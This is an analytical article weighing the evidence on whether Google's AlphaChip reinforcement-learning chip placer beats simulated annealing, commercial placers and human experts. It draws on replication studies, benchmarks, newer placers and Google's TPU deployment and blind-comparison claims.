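In 2023 the group used 26 collectors and 8 GPUs, compared with 512 collectors and 16 GPUs for the *Nature* paper. For the 2025 study, it raised the number of collectors to 256 but kept 8 GPUs.

Both sides cite Yue and colleagues on whether the San Diego group's smaller set-up was enough. Goldie and colleagues point to Yue and colleagues' finding that more GPUs gave faster training and better final layouts. But the largest setting in that experiment was 8 GPUs, which Yue and colleagues recommended because it allowed the full batch size of 1,024. The San Diego group used the same batch size. Yue and colleagues also found that extra collectors speed up training without changing the quality of the result. On this evidence, the smaller set-up should have slowed the group's training without making its layouts worse. Training was slower, at about 0.9 steps per second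 on Ariane, compared with 2.3 in Google's published run.

Google publishes reference scores for its own 7nm version of Ariane, which work out to a proxy cost of 0.787. The San Diego group's runs scored 0.772 from scratch and 0.761 with the pre-trained model. The group could therefore match Google's results on the only circuit where outsiders can compare them, although Ariane is also the easiest of the three.

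Meeting Google's demand made the method look far more expensive. Counting one GPU as ten processors, as the *Nature* paper does, Cheng and colleagues give these totals for BlackParrot at 45nm:

| Method | Running time (hours) | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained model | 64.0 | 21,507 |
| Training from scratch | 56.8 | 19,068 |
| Annealing | 11.2 | 896 |
| CMP | 0.33 | 2.64 |
| RePlAce | 0.31 | 0.31 |

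The model's total excludes Google's earlier pre-training. At the cloud prices in the paper, fine-tuning cost about $2,100 and annealing about $36. A company would pay the difference for a better block, so the cost is a drawback mainly because the layouts were not better. The waiting time matters more, because engineers revise a block many times and 64 hours per attempt would slow them down.

Learning from scratch takes many layouts, partly because each one yields only a single score at the end. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) also lists low sample efficiency as a weakness of AlphaChip, and proposes learning from expert layouts instead.

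### Training stopped early

Goldie and colleagues found that none of the four training curves the group had posted for its 2023 runs had levelled off. The curves for BlackParrot and MemPool at 12nm were still improving when training ended. The group had used the 200 iterations that Google's instructions suggested for Ariane, but larger circuits may well need more.

The group first tested longer training after the 2023 paper, using the old code. TILOS reports 45nm runs of 600 iterations, three times the original number. MemPool's proxy cost did not improve. Ariane's did, but its final measurements barely changed. On BlackParrot, wirelength fell from 36.8 to 30.9 metres, slightly less than the 31.6 logged for the 2023 annealer, and total slack was much better than the annealer's. TILOS concludes that the comparison with annealing and human experts does not change qualitatively. That is true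 of the human expert, whose layout had 25.9 metres of wire, but the longer run removed annealing's lead on BlackParrot.

For the 2025 study, the group doubled the number of iterations to 400 and kept the best layout from the whole run. Training from scratch on BlackParrot at 45nm gave 47.8 metres of wire, 30% more than in 2023. Even the pre-trained model's layout, at 33.2 metres, used more wire than the old code had when trained from scratch for 600 iterations.

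A change in Google's code may be part of the reason. The older version ran 1,024 episodes per iteration by default, and the newer one runs 256, which Google said helps training. If the group used the defaults both times, 400 iterations in 2025 covered about 102,000 layouts, half as many as 200 iterations did in 2023 and a sixth as many as the 600-iteration run. The network still received more rounds of updates, so this does not prove that the 2025 runs were too short, but it makes doubling the iterations a weaker answer to Google's complaint than it sounds, at least for BlackParrot.

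More training might therefore have improved the model's results, but it would have had to improve them a great deal to match the other layouts. The best BlackParrot run from either version of the code had 19% more wire than the human layout and 7% more than the new annealer's, and its total slack was four times the human layout's.

### Runs that fail or disagree

Some runs failed to learn, which Cheng and colleagues call divergence. The training error stopped falling and the layouts did not improve. This happened unpredictably, even between two runs on Ariane at 12nm with the same machine, settings, netlist and random seed. One produced a good layout and the other produced nothing useful. The group does not know the cause. It restarted failed runs at least twice before counting them as failures, which adds to the computation needed.

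The method was more likely to fail on larger blocks. The group built these by joining two or four copies of Google's 7nm Ariane. Training from scratch failed in all three attempts on the four-copy version, which has 532 macros. Google's pre-trained model produced a layout after 189 hours. A model that the group had pre-trained on variants of the smaller versions also produced one, though with 42% more wire. This is good evidence for pre-training. It also makes it plausible that the method had handled blocks of over 500 macros in production, as Google stated in its 2024 addendum to the *Nature* paper. However, annealing produced a layout with 12% less estimated wirelength in 10 hours.

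Even successful runs varied. The group trained the system from scratch nine times on Ariane at 7nm, three times with each of three seeds, and ran annealing with ten seeds:

| Measure, average ± standard deviation | Training from scratch | Annealing |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy cost | 0.949 ± 0.010 | 0.926 ± 0.010 |
| Routed wirelength (m) | 1.008 ± 0.015 | 0.898 ± 0.005 |
| Worst slack (ps) | −136 ± 30 | −105 ± 21 |
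| Total slack (ns) | −160 ± 88 | −94 ± 33 |

Every annealing run had shorter wires than every learning run, so chance cannot explain that gap. Timing varied much more from run to run. Three learning runs with the same seed gave total slacks of −164, −228 and −355. Annealing gives identical results when the seed stays the same, but its total slack ranged from −37 to −141 across different seeds.

This weakens the one result in the main comparison that favours Google's method over annealing. For Ariane at 7nm, the main table uses the annealing run with the worst total slack of ten, −141, and the pre-trained model did better, at −105. But annealing's average was −94, which is better than the pre-trained model's result. The group did not repeat the pre-trained runs, so nobody knows whether −105 was lucky or typical. Five or six wins out of nine on such a noisy measure is weak evidence of which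 method gives better timing.

The evidence that human experts did better on the large circuits is stronger. They led on nearly every measure in all six tests, and on BlackParrot at 45nm and 7nm the model's total negative slack was more than four times as large as theirs.

### Old process nodes

Google's blocks are at 7nm or below, while the 2023 tests were at 45nm and 12nm. Goldie and colleagues explain that below 10nm, factories often need several exposures to print one layer of wiring, so congestion appears at lower densities. They suggest that the weights in the method's objective function might need adjusting for older nodes.

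The group added tests with ASAP7, an open 7nm design kit from Arizona State University and the chip company Arm. On the larger circuits, Google's method fell further behind the human experts at 7nm, the opposite of what should have happened if old nodes had been holding it back. The pre-trained model's wires on BlackParrot were 28% longer than the human's at 45nm and 36% longer at 7nm. On MemPool the gap grew from 5% to 11%. The model gained only on Ariane, where its wires went from 7% longer than the human's to 14% shorter, although the human layout still had better total slack.

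ASAP7 is an academic kit that no factory uses, so it may not present some of the difficulties Google has in mind. The group therefore also converted Google's Ariane file, which appears to describe a 7nm design for the manufacturer TSMC, into a standard format. The file lacks the timing and layout data needed for a full run, so the group could measure only half-perimeter wirelength after placing the standard cells. Annealing's wirelength was 14% lower than the pre-trained model's, and CMP's was 21% lower. The model's wirelength was within 1% of the human expert's.

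The larger versions of this block show how well each method scales. Four copies of Ariane should need about four times as much wire as one. The pre-trained model used 3.7% more than that, and annealing used 6.4% more. Annealing's advantage shrank as the block grew, as its critics would expect, but it still used clearly less wire than the model at 532 macros.

### A commercial tool newer than the method

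The version of CMP in the 2023 study came with Innovus 21.1, and Google's authors object that it could have built on their work. But CMP has been part of Innovus since 2019, before Google's first preprint of April 2020, and Cheng and colleagues tested the older releases on Ariane at 7nm:

| Placer | Routed wirelength (m) | Total slack (ns) |
|---|---|---|
| CMP 19.1 | 0.880 | −129 |
| CMP 20.1 | 0.885 | −197 |
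| CMP 21.1 | 0.844 | −146 |
| Google's pre-trained model | 1.015 | −105 |

The 2019 version's wires were 13% shorter than the pre-trained model's, so CMP had an advantage on wirelength before Google's work could have influenced it. The model had better total slack than all three versions, but its leads over 19.1 and 21.1 were smaller than the usual variation between training runs. The group did not report the same test for MemPool or for BlackParrot, where CMP's lead on wirelength is largest.

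Google's own evidence, by contrast, favours its method. Goldie and colleagues describe a comparison from May 2020 on 20 TPU blocks, in which engineers ranked layouts by final quality without knowing which method had made them, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. Google's method beat one leading commercial placer 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with the remaining blocks tied. They do not name the two products, and say licence terms prevent them from publishing comparisons with commercial tools. The two sets of results may differ because the blocks differ or because Google's engineers ran the commercial tools differently, but outsiders cannot test either explanation.

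### Whether a lower proxy cost makes a better chip

The learning system gets feedback only from the proxy cost, so its value depends on whether lower proxy costs lead to better blocks. The group collected 30 layouts of Ariane at 7nm with proxy costs below 1.0, finished all of them, and used Kendall's coefficient to compare their ranking by proxy cost with their rankings by the quality of the finished blocks. The coefficient is the share of layout pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 if the rankings always agree and 0 if they agree half the time.

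| Final measure | Correlation with proxy cost | Pairs in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Routed wirelength | 0.40 | 70% |
| Power | 0.32 | 66% |
| Total slack | 0.09 | 55% |
| Standard-cell area | 0.06 | 53% |
| Worst slack | 0.05 | 53% |

With 30 layouts, chance alone often produces correlations of about 0.1, so the last three are indistinguishable from no correlation. The proxy cost is a fair guide to wirelength and power but gives almost no information about timing.

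Goldie and colleagues had already answered similar figures from 2023. They argued that a weak signal can be enough, since language models learn useful abilities from predicting the next word, which is also a noisy guide to what their makers want. This is a reasonable argument for a signal that is right 70% of the time, which can help a search over thousands of layouts, but a signal that is right 53% of the time helps much less. Whether the signal was strong enough has to be judged from the finished blocks.

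Google also objected that the group had left out layouts with high proxy costs. The human layouts help to answer this, because most of them have such costs. On Ariane at 45nm, the human expert's layout scored 1.164 on Google's proxy cost, 37% worse than the 0.848 of the system trained from scratch. After routing, the two layouts used the same power and nearly the same length of wire, and the human layout's total slack was −47 nanoseconds, against −119 for the system's. Most of the human layout's extra proxy cost came from predicted congestion, but neither finished layout violated the design rules. On BlackParrot at 45nm, the human layout had the worst proxy cost of the six methods and annealing had the best, but the human layout's wires were 10% shorter than annealing's and its total slack was about a ninth as large.

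The weights explain some of this. The group used 0.5 for both congestion and density, which is Google's default for congestion and the value its engineers recommended for density. At that weight, the two dominate the score. With the 0.01 printed in the *Nature* paper, the human's BlackParrot layout would score 0.078, better than the pre-trained model's 0.084. On Ariane, the system trained from scratch would still lead, with 0.117 against 0.128. Different weights might therefore have led Google's method to better BlackParrot layouts, and Goldie and colleagues reasonably complain that the group did not adjust the weights for older nodes. But the formula doesn't measure timing, and changing the weights would not fix that.

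### What the study could not test

Google's TPU blocks are still not public. The San Diego results cover three open designs and some enlarged copies of one of them. Google says its method works best on blocks similar to those it was trained on, so the pre-trained model could do worse than other methods on BlackParrot and still do better on the next TPU's memory controller.

The group also left out the variant that Google's authors now recommend, in which DREAMPlace positions the standard-cell clusters during training. Cheng and colleagues excluded it because they wanted to test the *Nature* paper's claims, not a mixture of reinforcement learning with techniques already known to work. That choice is reasonable for judging the paper, but it makes the results less informative about the best that Google's method can do today. In an early trial from March 2023, described in TILOS's log, the group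 trained the old code with DREAMPlace from scratch at 45nm. The wires came out slightly shorter on Ariane but 19% longer on BlackParrot and 7% longer on MemPool.

Google does not appear to have published a reply to the 2025 study. Goldie and colleagues' critique dates from November 2024 and covers only the earlier study. Patrick Madden, a computer scientist at Binghamton, told Communications of the ACM that if AlphaChip works, Google could run the public benchmarks itself and show everyone how good it is. Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded Ricursive Intelligence, a chip-design company that, according to VKTR, debuted in December 2025, the same month the journal accepted the San Diego paper.

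## Other learned and classical placers tested since 2021

Since 2021, other groups have tried many ways of applying learning to macro placement besides Google's. Cheng and colleagues complain that papers on the newer reinforcement-learning placers report results only on old contest circuits and include no measurements after routing. In studies that test more thoroughly, analytical placers mostly perform better, though some recent programs improve on an analytical placer by adding a learned component.

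### Google's follow-up on public circuits

In September 2021, three months after the *Nature* paper, *Delving into Macro Placement with Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Songhori et al., 2021) tested an improved version of Google's method on public circuits. Goldie and Mirhoseini were among the co-authors. The team made every macro movable in nine circuits from a 2015 contest, then compared the original macro positions with those from DREAMPlace and from the learning system. A commercial tool completed each layout up to a first, coarse routing.

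On average, estimated wirelength was 6% longer with the original positions than with the learning system's, and 9% longer with DREAMPlace's. The learning system beat DREAMPlace on seven of the nine circuits and had the shortest wires of the three on five. Two of the co-authors, Jiang and Pan, had helped develop DREAMPlace, so they probably knew how to run it well.

But each circuit has only four to seven macros, and a TPU block can have hundreds. Markov's objection to these circuits is therefore strong, and Jiang and colleagues themselves call them relatively simple and unlike industrial designs. They also tested four confidential blocks with 768 to 1,026 macros, but there they compared only two versions of their own method. Using DREAMPlace instead of the force-directed routine during training shortened the wires by up to 4%. The paper compares the method with a rival only on the small circuits,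 and it gives no figures for timing or power.

### How the newer placers work

MaskPlace, a reinforcement-learning placer from 2022, rewards the network after every move, whereas Google's design gives no reward until the last macro is placed. MaskPlace computes a "wire mask", a map of how much the estimated wirelength would grow if the next macro went on each grid cell. For example, a net with pins at (1,2) and (4,6) has a half-perimeter wirelength of 7. A third pin at (3,3) would add nothing, while one at (6,3) would widen the box and add 2. The network takes this map as input, and its reward for each move is the negative of the increase. The increases add up to the total wirelength for the macros, so the goal is still short wires, but the network learns sooner which moves were bad.

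ChiPFormer (2023) learns from stored layouts instead of starting with its own trial and error. Its network trains on sequences of past moves and the wirelength they led to. To place a new circuit, engineers set an ambitiously low target wirelength, and the network predicts the moves that should produce it. They can then fine-tune the network on that circuit.

WireMask-BBO (2023) keeps the wire mask but drops the neural network. Its evolutionary version, WireMask-EA, repeatedly alters good layouts. A greedy routine then makes each altered layout legal by putting every macro where the mask shows the smallest increase in wirelength.

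AutoDMP, Nvidia's placer, runs DREAMPlace, an ordinary analytical placer, many times with different settings. It uses a statistical model learned from the earlier results to choose which settings to try next, but DREAMPlace still moves the components.

Vint Lee and colleagues applied diffusion models, which work more like image generators, to chip placement in 2024. During training, the network learns to remove random noise added to the positions in a layout. To make a new layout, it starts from noisy positions and removes the noise in steps. It can move all the components at every step, whereas Google's policy cannot move a macro after placing it. *Reinforcement Learning Policy as Macro Regulator Rather than Macro Placer* (2024) addresses the same problem by training a network, MaskRegulate, to adjust an existing layout instead of building one from scratch.

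### The 2023 contest

Markov cites a 2023 research contest in which no reinforcement-learning method reached the top five. It was the first contest of MLCAD, a workshop on machine learning in chip design. Bustany, Gasparyan and colleagues describe the rules and entries in *The 2023 MLCAD FPGA Macro Placement Benchmark Design Suite and Contest Results*. The organisers, including Kahng, came from the chipmaker AMD and UC San Diego.

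Nineteen teams took part and eight submitted final programs. The six ranked entries all used classical optimisation, mostly analytical placement followed by a matching step that assigned macros to legal sites. A University of British Columbia team used reinforcement learning to set the parameters of simulated annealing, but its late entry crashed on every design. Google did not enter. The ranking therefore does not show how a working reinforcement-learning placer compares with classical ones.

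The task also differed from Google's. The organisers describe only a 16nm AMD FPGA, although Markov writes that the contest covered both FPGAs and ASICs. An FPGA is a chip that customers program after manufacture, while an ASIC, such as a TPU, is built for one purpose. An FPGA's memory and multiplier blocks sit in fixed columns, so placing a macro means assigning part of the circuit to one of these blocks. Bustany and colleagues write that placers for ASICs are not directly applicable to FPGAs.

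A slow method would have scored badly however good its layouts. Each score was a time term multiplied by a congestion term, and lower was better. The time term was 1 plus the number of hours the commercial tool needed to finish the layout, plus the number of minutes the macro placer took beyond the first ten. For the leading teams, it came to about 1.55. A six-hour run like the one in the *Nature* paper would have raised it to about 351.5, so an equally good layout would have scored about 227 times worse. A pre-trained network that needed no fine-tuning could have avoided the penalty, but someone would first have had to adapt it to FPGAs.

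The contest shows which methods researchers chose when they needed a fast, reliable placer within a few months, but it is very weak evidence about the quality of Google's TPU layouts.

Classical search also won a macro placement challenge that the trading firm Hudson River Trading held with the company Partcl. In *How team Archgen Ranked First in the HRT (Hudson River Trading)*, naveenvenkat explains that the winning team generated many starting layouts, removed overlaps, kept the few with the best scores for proxy cost and congestion, and used the remaining time to repair them. It helped to add artificial space around the smaller macros before removing overlaps, because the baseline layout packed them too tightly in the wrong places.

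### Why a lead in wirelength can vanish

*Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* introduced ChiPBench, a set of 20 open circuits that researchers can take from hardware description to final routing with free software. The team, from the University of Science and Technology of China and Huawei, used the eight circuits that have macros (10 to 136 each) to compare six macro placers with the one built into OpenROAD, the free design software that completed all the layouts.

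The figures below are averages relative to OpenROAD's own placer, which scores 1.00 on every measure. Lower is better.

| Placer | Estimated wirelength, macros only | Estimated wirelength, all nets | Routed wirelength | Worst slack | Total slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaskPlace | 1.68 | 1.12 | 1.15 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| ChiPFormer | 0.68 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.36 |
| WireMask-EA | 0.65 | 1.03 | 1.10 | 1.09 | 1.00 |
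| Annealing | 0.84 | 1.04 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.31 |
| DREAMPlace | 0.86 | 0.97 | 1.06 | 1.11 | 1.03 |
| AutoDMP | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 1.20 | 1.54 |

Five of the six placers beat OpenROAD on the macros-only estimate, but only AutoDMP had shorter wires after routing. None of the six beat OpenROAD on power or worst slack. The two reinforcement-learning placers, MaskPlace and ChiPFormer, did no better overall than the others.

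This is partly because the macros-only estimate leaves out most of the wire. On the benchmark's bp processor, WireMask-EA's macros-only estimate was 6% lower than OpenROAD's, but its routed wires were 20% longer. The macros-only estimate was only 1.5% of the estimate for all nets. Placing macros close together shortens the connections between them, but it can also block space that the standard cells need.

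Timing can get worse even when total routed wire length falls. On the benchmark's version of Ariane, AutoDMP's routed wires were 17% shorter than OpenROAD's, but its worst negative slack was about twice as large and its total negative slack more than three times as large. MaskPlace had the longest wires of all seven placers on this circuit but the best timing. Total wire length is a sum over about 185,000 nets, while timing depends on the slowest paths, so a placer can reduce the total while lengthening the few wires that limit timing.

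The later steps also respond to the layout. To speed up a long wire, the software inserts buffers, small amplifiers that split it into shorter pieces. The delay of a bare wire grows roughly with the square of its length, so if one buffer splits a wire in half, each half has about a quarter of the original delay. The total is then about half the original delay, plus the delay of the buffer. On Ariane, the software inserted fewer buffers into AutoDMP's layout, which saved area and power but left the slow paths slow.

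Most of the six placers ChiPBench tested could not enforce a minimum gap between macros, which sometimes caused errors in later steps and gave OpenROAD's own placer an advantage. Results also varied widely between circuits. MaskPlace's total slack averaged 0.98 but ranged from 0.20 on one circuit to 1.90 on another. The study did not test Google's method, so it is more relevant to the promise of reinforcement learning in general than to AlphaChip.

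### Learning from expert layouts

Despite these results, learned placers still commonly train on half-perimeter wirelength, as *DiversePlace* (2026) notes. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* tries to avoid this by learning the reward from layouts made with the help of a human expert.

The researchers, from Nanjing University and Huawei, collected expert layouts for two circuits, one from each benchmark set they used. They turned each layout into a sequence of moves, as if the expert had placed the macros one at a time, and trained a network to give the expert's moves high rewards. A second network, with the same design as MaskPlace's, then learned to place macros using this reward. The researchers also checked how often a reward was higher for the expert's position than for a set of random legal ones. On superblue1, a circuit from the 2015 contest, this was true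 of MaskPlace's wirelength reward only 12% of the time, compared with 78% for the better of the two learned versions on new circuits.

After a first, coarse routing of seven other circuits from that contest, this version's wires were 9% shorter than MaskPlace's and 15% shorter than DREAMPlace 4.1.0's. It also had much less congestion. The claim that it matches experts is too generous, because on the two circuits that supplied the expert layouts, its wires were 12% and 16% longer than the expert's and its total slack was worse.

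### A stronger analytical rival

The results of these comparisons depend heavily on the version of DREAMPlace. In *See it to Place it*, Uchendu, Goel and colleagues (2026) ran version 4.3.0 on eight circuits from the 2015 contest, with 99 to 1,629 macros each. DREAMPlace's estimated wirelength was 34% to 59% lower than the published figures for MaskPlace. Earlier papers had reported beating DREAMPlace, but they used older versions. In the published figures that Uchendu and colleagues cite, MaskPlace beats DREAMPlace 4.0 on seven of the eight circuits.

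Some of this gap may come from differences in set-up, because the older figures come from another paper and those for 4.3.0 are the best of 2,000 runs. But the 9% gain over MaskPlace from learning the expert's reward would probably be too small to close it. Uchendu and colleagues conclude that earlier learned placers have struggled to beat the newest analytical one. Their conclusion is more convincing because two of the colleagues, Songhori and Joe Jiang, also co-wrote the *Nature* paper.

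Their own program, VeoPlace, uses AI to guide DREAMPlace instead of replacing it. A vision-language model, which takes in both text and images, receives pictures of up to 25 earlier layouts with their wirelengths and suggests a region for each of up to 256 macros. DREAMPlace then minimises

W + λD + λ_A × Σ (distance of each macro from its suggested position)²

The first two terms are the usual ones for wirelength and crowding. The third pulls the macros towards the suggestions, and a small weight λ_A lets DREAMPlace depart from them. Later requests to the model use the new layouts and their scores.

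VeoPlace shortened DREAMPlace's estimated wirelength on all eight circuits, by 0.5% to 4.4%, for about two extra hours and $7 per run. The team also tried replacing the model's suggestions with random regions, or with the positions from the best layout so far. Both alternatives did worse, even with twice as many attempts, so the model contributes something useful. The team's hypothesis that the model reasons about space is less well supported, because removing the images, or attaching them to the wrong layouts, changed the results by less than 0.8%.

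The team then took four open 45nm designs through to final routing. VeoPlace's wires were 1% to 3% shorter than those of DREAMPlace alone on three designs and 1% longer on the fourth. WireMask-EA and two other recent placers, EGPlace and LaMPlace, had wires 11% to 39% longer than DREAMPlace's. VeoPlace's small lead in estimated wirelength mostly remained after routing, but the timing results are little help in comparing the placers. On the largest design, every method missed the clock deadline by about 150 nanoseconds, so no macro placement could have come close to meeting it. VeoPlace and DREAMPlace differed clearly on total slack on only one design, a version of Ariane, where the gap was 15%.

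Other researchers have language models write parts of the placer. EvoPlace (2025) uses them to improve the optimisation algorithm inside an analytical placer. In *Order Matters* (2026), a language model writes rules for the order in which a greedy placer handles macros. Some rules fix the whole order in advance, while others choose each macro based on what is already on the block. Google decided against letting its own network choose the order because that would have required extra moves. A general rule avoids them, since the placer can apply the same rule at every step.

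## Google's use of the method in its own chips

Goldie and colleagues respond to the poor results on public circuits partly by pointing out that Google has used the method's layouts in several generations of TPU. They argue that Google would not have done so if the layouts were bad. They also describe an unpublished comparison from 2020 in which the method beat commercial software on TPU blocks.

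### The layouts Google reports

Goldie and colleagues give a date and a layout count for each of four chips. Three of the chips are TPUs, and Google DeepMind has also charted how much shorter their wires were, on average, than in layouts by the TPU physical design team. The Decoder reports two of those averages as numbers.

| Chip | Date | AlphaChip layouts | Average cut in wirelength |
|---|---|---|---|
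| TPU v5e | August 2020 | 10 | 3.2% |
| TPU v5p | September 2021 | 15 | between the other two |
| Trillium (sixth generation) | October 2022 | 25 | 6.2% |
| Axion | March 2024 | 7 | not published |

The TPU dates are tape-out dates. The v5p entry follows from a remark by Goldie and colleagues that the method's lead over human experts grew with each generation. For Axion, a general-purpose processor for data centres, they write only that Google "adopted" the layouts. They add that the method is used in other Alphabet hardware that they cannot yet name.

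Google has published much less about later chips. In November 2025, a post on Google's blog, *3 things to know about Ironwood, our latest TPU* (Marini, 2025), credited AlphaChip with "superior layouts for the last three TPU generations, including Ironwood", the seventh generation. Google's chip architects had claimed less that August at Hot Chips, an industry conference. A slide in their presentation, *Ironwood* (Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy, 2025), listed "AI based ALU circuits, floor plan optimization" last among nine features of the chip. (ALUs are the circuits that do arithmetic.) According to ServeTheHome's *Google Ironwood TPU Swings for Reasoning Model Leadership at Hot Chips 2025* (2025), the AlphaChip team helped with this work. None of these three sources gives a number of layouts or a wirelength for Ironwood.

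It is unclear whether Google used the method for its eighth generation of TPUs, announced in April 2026 as two chips, TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for running models. Neither Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs* nor Gupta and Mugazambi's *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (2026) mentions AlphaChip. At that year's Hot Chips, Google showed a slide titled "TPUs Build TPUs". ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that AI models reduced the power use of TPU 8t and saved area on parts of both chips, but does not name the models. AlphaChip doesn't optimise area, so the area savings suggest that Google used another program, perhaps one that designs arithmetic circuits.

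Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026) also don't mention AlphaChip in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, their retrospective on five generations of training TPUs. They rank six early design decisions that proved their worth, starting with the grid of multipliers that does most of the arithmetic. I wouldn't read much into the omission.

The article is about what the chips contain rather than how engineers laid them out. Two of its writers had mentioned AI floorplanning on their slide a year earlier.

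### What the figures leave out

Google has not published the number of blocks in any of these chips. Mirhoseini and colleagues write that a chip has "dozens". The method laid out most of Trillium's blocks if the chip has 30, but just over a quarter if it has 90. Goldie and colleagues say the share of blocks rose with each generation, but outsiders cannot check this from the number of layouts alone. That number may also understate the method's contribution, since engineers can use one layout several times. Every training TPU, for example, has two copies of its main processing core.

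Google has not published how many macros the blocks contain or how full they are, so their difficulty is unknown too. The only scores from a sixth-generation block come from the test in which Goldie and colleagues left out the initial placement. That test compared AlphaChip with itself, and they do not say whether the block was among the 25. A reader commenting on *Updates Spark Uproar*, a Communications of the ACM news article about AlphaChip, pointed out that the block was sparse, at about 24% density, and had between a twelfth and a quarter as much wire as the blocks in the *Nature* paper. Bad layouts are less likely on such a block.

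The averages are hard to interpret without knowing which blocks they cover. Suppose the method's wires are 6% shorter than the engineers' on five blocks and 6% longer on five others. If Google uses the method's layouts only for the first five and averages over those, it will report a 6% reduction, even though the method is no better than the engineers overall. Google would still benefit from having a second set of layouts to choose from, but another placer might have provided an equally useful set.

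Even a fair average would cover only wirelength, since Google gives no timing, power or congestion figures for these layouts. Shorter wires can come with worse timing, as AutoDMP's did on Ariane in the ChiPBench tests. Some of the reduction may also come from other software. If the v5e layouts went through the final round of simulated annealing that Google at first used in production, that step's gain of about 1% could account for nearly a third of the layouts' 3.2% reduction.

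### The blind comparison of May 2020

The deployment figures compare the method only with Google's engineers. The public evidence on how it compares with commercial placers on TPU blocks is a short account by Goldie and colleagues of a study Google ran three months before the v5e tape-out.

The study covered 20 TPU blocks and four sources of layouts: the learning system, human experts, and the latest versions of two leading commercial placers. It had two rounds:

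1. The physical design engineer responsible for each block ranked the anonymised layouts by their final quality measures, without knowing which method had produced which.
2. A panel of seven physical design experts reviewed each ranking, including the ties.

Google then revealed which method had made each layout. The learning system had produced the best layout most often, followed by the human experts and then the commercial placers. It beat one commercial placer on 13 blocks, lost on 4 and tied on 3. It beat the other on 15, lost on 1 and tied on 4.

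These results are unlikely to be due to chance. If the learning system were only as good as each commercial placer and each untied block were a coin toss, it would win by 13 to 4 or better about one time in 41, and by 15 to 1 or better about one time in 3,900.

The study's design has other strengths. It used four times as many blocks as the main table of the *Nature* paper, and they were the kind of block the method was built for. The engineers judged final quality, not the proxy cost. Ranking the layouts meant weighing timing, power and wirelength against each other, and hiding the source of each layout kept a preference for one method from affecting that judgement. The engineers also had good reason to rank honestly, since they were responsible for the blocks and there was no public dispute in May 2020 that could have swayed them.

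But outsiders have only the totals, which the method's developers published more than four years later. Several details could change what those totals mean:

- **The commercial runs.** Goldie and colleagues do not name the products or describe the settings, the running time or who operated them. A placer at its default settings may do much worse than one that an expert has tuned to the block.
- **The number of attempts.** If one method submitted the best of many layouts and another submitted its only one, the contest was uneven.
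- **The training blocks.** Goldie and colleagues do not say whether the blind study included any of the blocks on which Google had pre-trained its network. They deny Markov's general charge that training data leaked into Google's tests.
- **The margin over human experts.** They give the order but no score. With four competitors and 20 blocks, a method could come first most often by winning only seven or eight.

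The blinding may also have been weaker for the human layouts, because an engineer who had worked on a block for weeks might have recognised the figures for the team's own layout. That would not affect the comparison between the learning system and the commercial placers.

Google did not name the products because licence terms prohibit publishing such comparisons. It could still publish each block's rankings with the products anonymised, along with the number of attempts and the running times. The study also left out simulated annealing, the older method that did best against Google's in later tests, so even a full release would not settle which of those two methods is better.

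### Whether use shows superiority

Markov suggests that Google may be "dogfooding" the method, meaning that it uses its own product even where the product is worse. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, notes that Markov works for Synopsys, whose design software competes with Google's method.

Goldie and colleagues call the suggestion absurd. They write that the TPU is a multi-billion-dollar project at the centre of Google's cloud and AI business, and that Google cares far more about the chip's efficiency than about a research paper. They add that winning the TPU team's trust took a long time, even after their layouts had better measured scores than the human experts' layouts, because the team's job was to deliver efficient, reliable chips without unnecessary risk.

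This convincingly answers the claim that Google knowingly puts bad layouts into its chips. Google's growing use of the method also counts against that claim. One chip would have been enough for publicity, but Google went from 10 layouts to 15 and then 25. The Trillium tape-out and the Axion layouts also came after Goldie and Mirhoseini had left the company in mid-2022, although Jeff Dean, the senior author of the *Nature* paper, still held a powerful position there.

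The answer is less convincing against the milder suspicion that Google favors its own method in close cases. If two layouts both meet the requirements and differ by 1% in power, Google can choose the one from its own method at almost no risk to the chip. In the *Nature* paper, the learning system's layouts and the engineers' layouts were within 2% of each other on power for two of the five blocks.

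Cheng and colleagues' more basic objection is that using a method in a product does not show that it is better than the alternatives. A company might adopt a method that only equals its engineers because it saves them time. Data Center Dynamics reports Google's claim that its method saves thousands of hours of human effort per TPU generation. That would be a good reason to use it, but annealing or a commercial placer might save as many hours.

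The San Diego results show why a lead over human engineers does not establish that AlphaChip beats existing methods. On BlackParrot and MemPool, the two larger circuits, Cadence's commercial placer, CMP, produced layouts with wires 4% to 11% shorter than the human experts' at 45nm and 7nm. Google reports wires 3.2% to 6.2% shorter than its own engineers'. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable because the blocks and the engineers differ. But a commercial placer that did as well on TPU blocks as CMP did on these circuits could also have produced Google's wirelength figures.

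The blind study is therefore more important to Google's case than the number of layouts in its chips. It indicates that two commercial placers did worse than both the learning system and the engineers on TPU blocks in 2020. Neither the study nor the deployment record shows how annealing would have done. Google is known to have compared the learning system with annealing on TPU blocks twice. The learning system did better in the 2020 preprint, and annealing did better in the unpublished *Stronger Baselines* study. Google also has little reason to look for a cheaper method once it has one that works. At San Diego's estimate of about $2,100 per block, fine-tuning for 25 blocks would cost $52,500, which is trivial for a TPU project even if each block needed many runs.

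Google and DeepMind did not supply benchmarks of AlphaChip's performance when Communications of the ACM asked for them in 2024. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told the magazine that people cannot say Google's claims are wrong, but that Google could have published results on public benchmarks.

### Adoption by other companies

MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer, is the only outside company that Google names as a user of AlphaChip. In a 2024 post, Google DeepMind says MediaTek extended AlphaChip to speed up the development of its most advanced chips while improving their power, performance and area. MediaTek's own statement in the post says it extended the technique "in combination with the industry's best practices" and gives no figures, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from AlphaChip.

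In a separate announcement, MediaTek describes a reinforcement-learning algorithm from its own research that balances several goals, including power, area and manufacturing yield. The company says it has already applied the algorithm to its Dimensity mobile chips. MediaTek's work therefore supports the claim that reinforcement learning is useful in chip design more strongly than the claim that Google's version beats other placers.

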